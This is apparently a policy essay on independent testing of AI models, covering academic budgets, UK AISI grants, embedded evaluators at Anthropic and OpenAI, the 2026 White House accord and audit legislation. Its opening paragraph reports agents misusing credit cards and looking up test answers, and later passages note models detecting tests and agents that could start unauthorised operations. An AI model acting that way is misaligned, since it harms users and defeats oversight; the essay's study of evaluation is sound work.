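Academics can publish what they like about models that anyone can use. For example, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a study led from Princeton, Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared nine models on nine tests of AI agents, running 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. The researchers also searched the run logs and found agents that had misused credit cards when booking flights, or had looked up the test online instead of solving it.

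Kapoor told the Associated Press that reading the records helps catch mistakes an agent makes along the way. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could mark a run as a success even if the agent had made a huge mistake. AISI learned the same lesson from its own July incident.

Kapoor's team had the budget to compare many models on short tasks but not to run many tests like AISI's. The study's nine models used about 2.5 billion tokens in total, while AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview up to 1 billion on a single simulated network. Other academics report similar limits. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower.

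University researchers also rarely see a model before its release. Testing a released model can be risky, because the company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test models in good faith. Low pay is another obstacle. The minimum stipend for a publicly funded doctoral student in Britain was £20,780 in 2025/26, less than a third of AISI's lowest technical salary.

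Joint work with a government office can remove some of these limits. AISI and academics from Oxford and other universities studied political persuasion in nearly 77,000 British adults, who talked with 19 models about 707 issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Few universities could afford a study this large alone, and AISI gained social science expertise that its engineers lack.

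AISI also pays for outside research. The AI Security Institute's job notice *Grants Manager* lists three schemes that together enabled more than £34 million of funding in 2025: Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. That is about half of AISI's £66 million budget for 2025/26, but partners supplied some of the money, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The notice gives good reasons for a government to fund outside researchers. AISI sees the work of companies, regulators and other countries, so it can direct money to questions that nobody else is studying. The grants also reach people who would not join the civil service or could not get security clearance. But a grant does not give a professor access to an unreleased model. AISI must also manage a conflict of interest, since Anthropic and Amazon help support the Alignment Project, which funds research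 on keeping AI systems under human control. Researchers who depend on that support might hesitate to criticise the two companies, though AISI's role in choosing the projects reduces that risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation that hoped to become one of these evaluators, explained why the change was needed.

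Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release, but a company may use a dangerous model internally long before then. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which testing a model cannot measure. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

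This argument applies to most of the tests AISI and CAISI have published. The two offices could make their tests harder and still not learn how a company supervises its agents at night. The European Commission could use its legal powers to find out, but it has not yet used them to evaluate a model.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, and on 15 October it announced an arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally protected information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR may object in public. Anthropic's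 other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need independence and should not own shares in the company. Anthropic's choice of Accenture is hard to reconcile with that aim. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

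OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and choose its own priorities within it.

Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches it. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that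 no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

The publication terms are better than the interview terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it separately. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge.

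Goodfire, one of the four evaluators, has a role closest to that of a contractor, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI recently considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

Embedded teams can therefore learn things that AISI and CAISI cannot, and METR's team at Anthropic has the strongest published terms. But the company still chooses the evaluators and can send them away. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. A full year of reports would give outsiders much better evidence on all three.

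### The accord and compulsory audits

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 turned the companies' promises into government policy without making them law. Companies that signed it pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC noted that it was still undecided who would pay the evaluators, what access they would have and whom they would report to. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

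The accord's pledges were vague enough to be easy to keep. OpenAI said its November programme supported its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thought this was plausibly true. But he took the company's silence about Altman's stronger promise as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from it. Companies that had planned to do more could in this way end up doing only what the accord asks.

Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo outside audits, so they cannot drop the scrutiny when it becomes inconvenient. How much an audit reveals still depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see.

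California's record shows how hard it is to agree on these points. An earlier draft of Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Two other bills from that year dealt with auditors. As introduced, Assembly Bill 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

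The draft Great American AI Act would do something similar for the whole country, with CAISI as the licensing body. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, according to Transformer. That would pay for about 220 people at the Institute for Progress's estimated cost per employee, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

### Checking the checkers

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if the government also encourages the largest companies to evaluate their own models or hire outsiders to do it. Duplicate tests would waste the time of scarce specialists. Officials might cite the private evaluators as a reason not to fund CAISI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that leaving companies to police their own models, without a clear role for government, weakens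 the independent checks on them.

The best argument for a government office is that somebody has to check the evaluators, and a company cannot do that for evaluators it has chosen. Evidence from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. Factories there used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with the state's regulator in which auditors were assigned to some factories at random and paid from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

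After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 as a permanent body to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. They pick riskier audits, so the typical rate is probably lower, but the result shows that a licence alone does not ensure careful work.

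An office that checked AI evaluators could assign them to developers, pay them from a levy on those developers and repeat a sample of their tests. It could also read the evidence that developers remove from public reports. This would need fewer staff than testing every model, but the staff would have to be as skilled as the evaluators, or they would miss the same errors. AI evaluations are also harder to repeat than pollution measurements, because developers change their models and two good teams can interpret the same record differently.

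Non-profits can already compare rival companies, a task often reserved for governments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them hard to shut down. However, all four companies took part voluntarily, and a fifth with worse controls could have declined.

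There are also few independent evaluators. METR is assessing OpenAI and Anthropic and is due to review AISI's July incident. It also works with AISI, a NIST consortium and the EU AI Office. A weakness in METR's methods could affect several of these bodies at once, and AISI might find it awkward to inspect METR while METR is reviewing AISI's incident. Governments could reduce this dependence by funding new evaluators, much as AISI's grants fund new research.

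A public office would also need to be more open than CAISI is now. In November METR published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, including the size of the company's cuts. CAISI's list of publications that month included no report on an American model since the June order. If Congress asked CAISI to license auditors without giving it a right to publish, the public could learn more from the auditors than from the office that inspects them.
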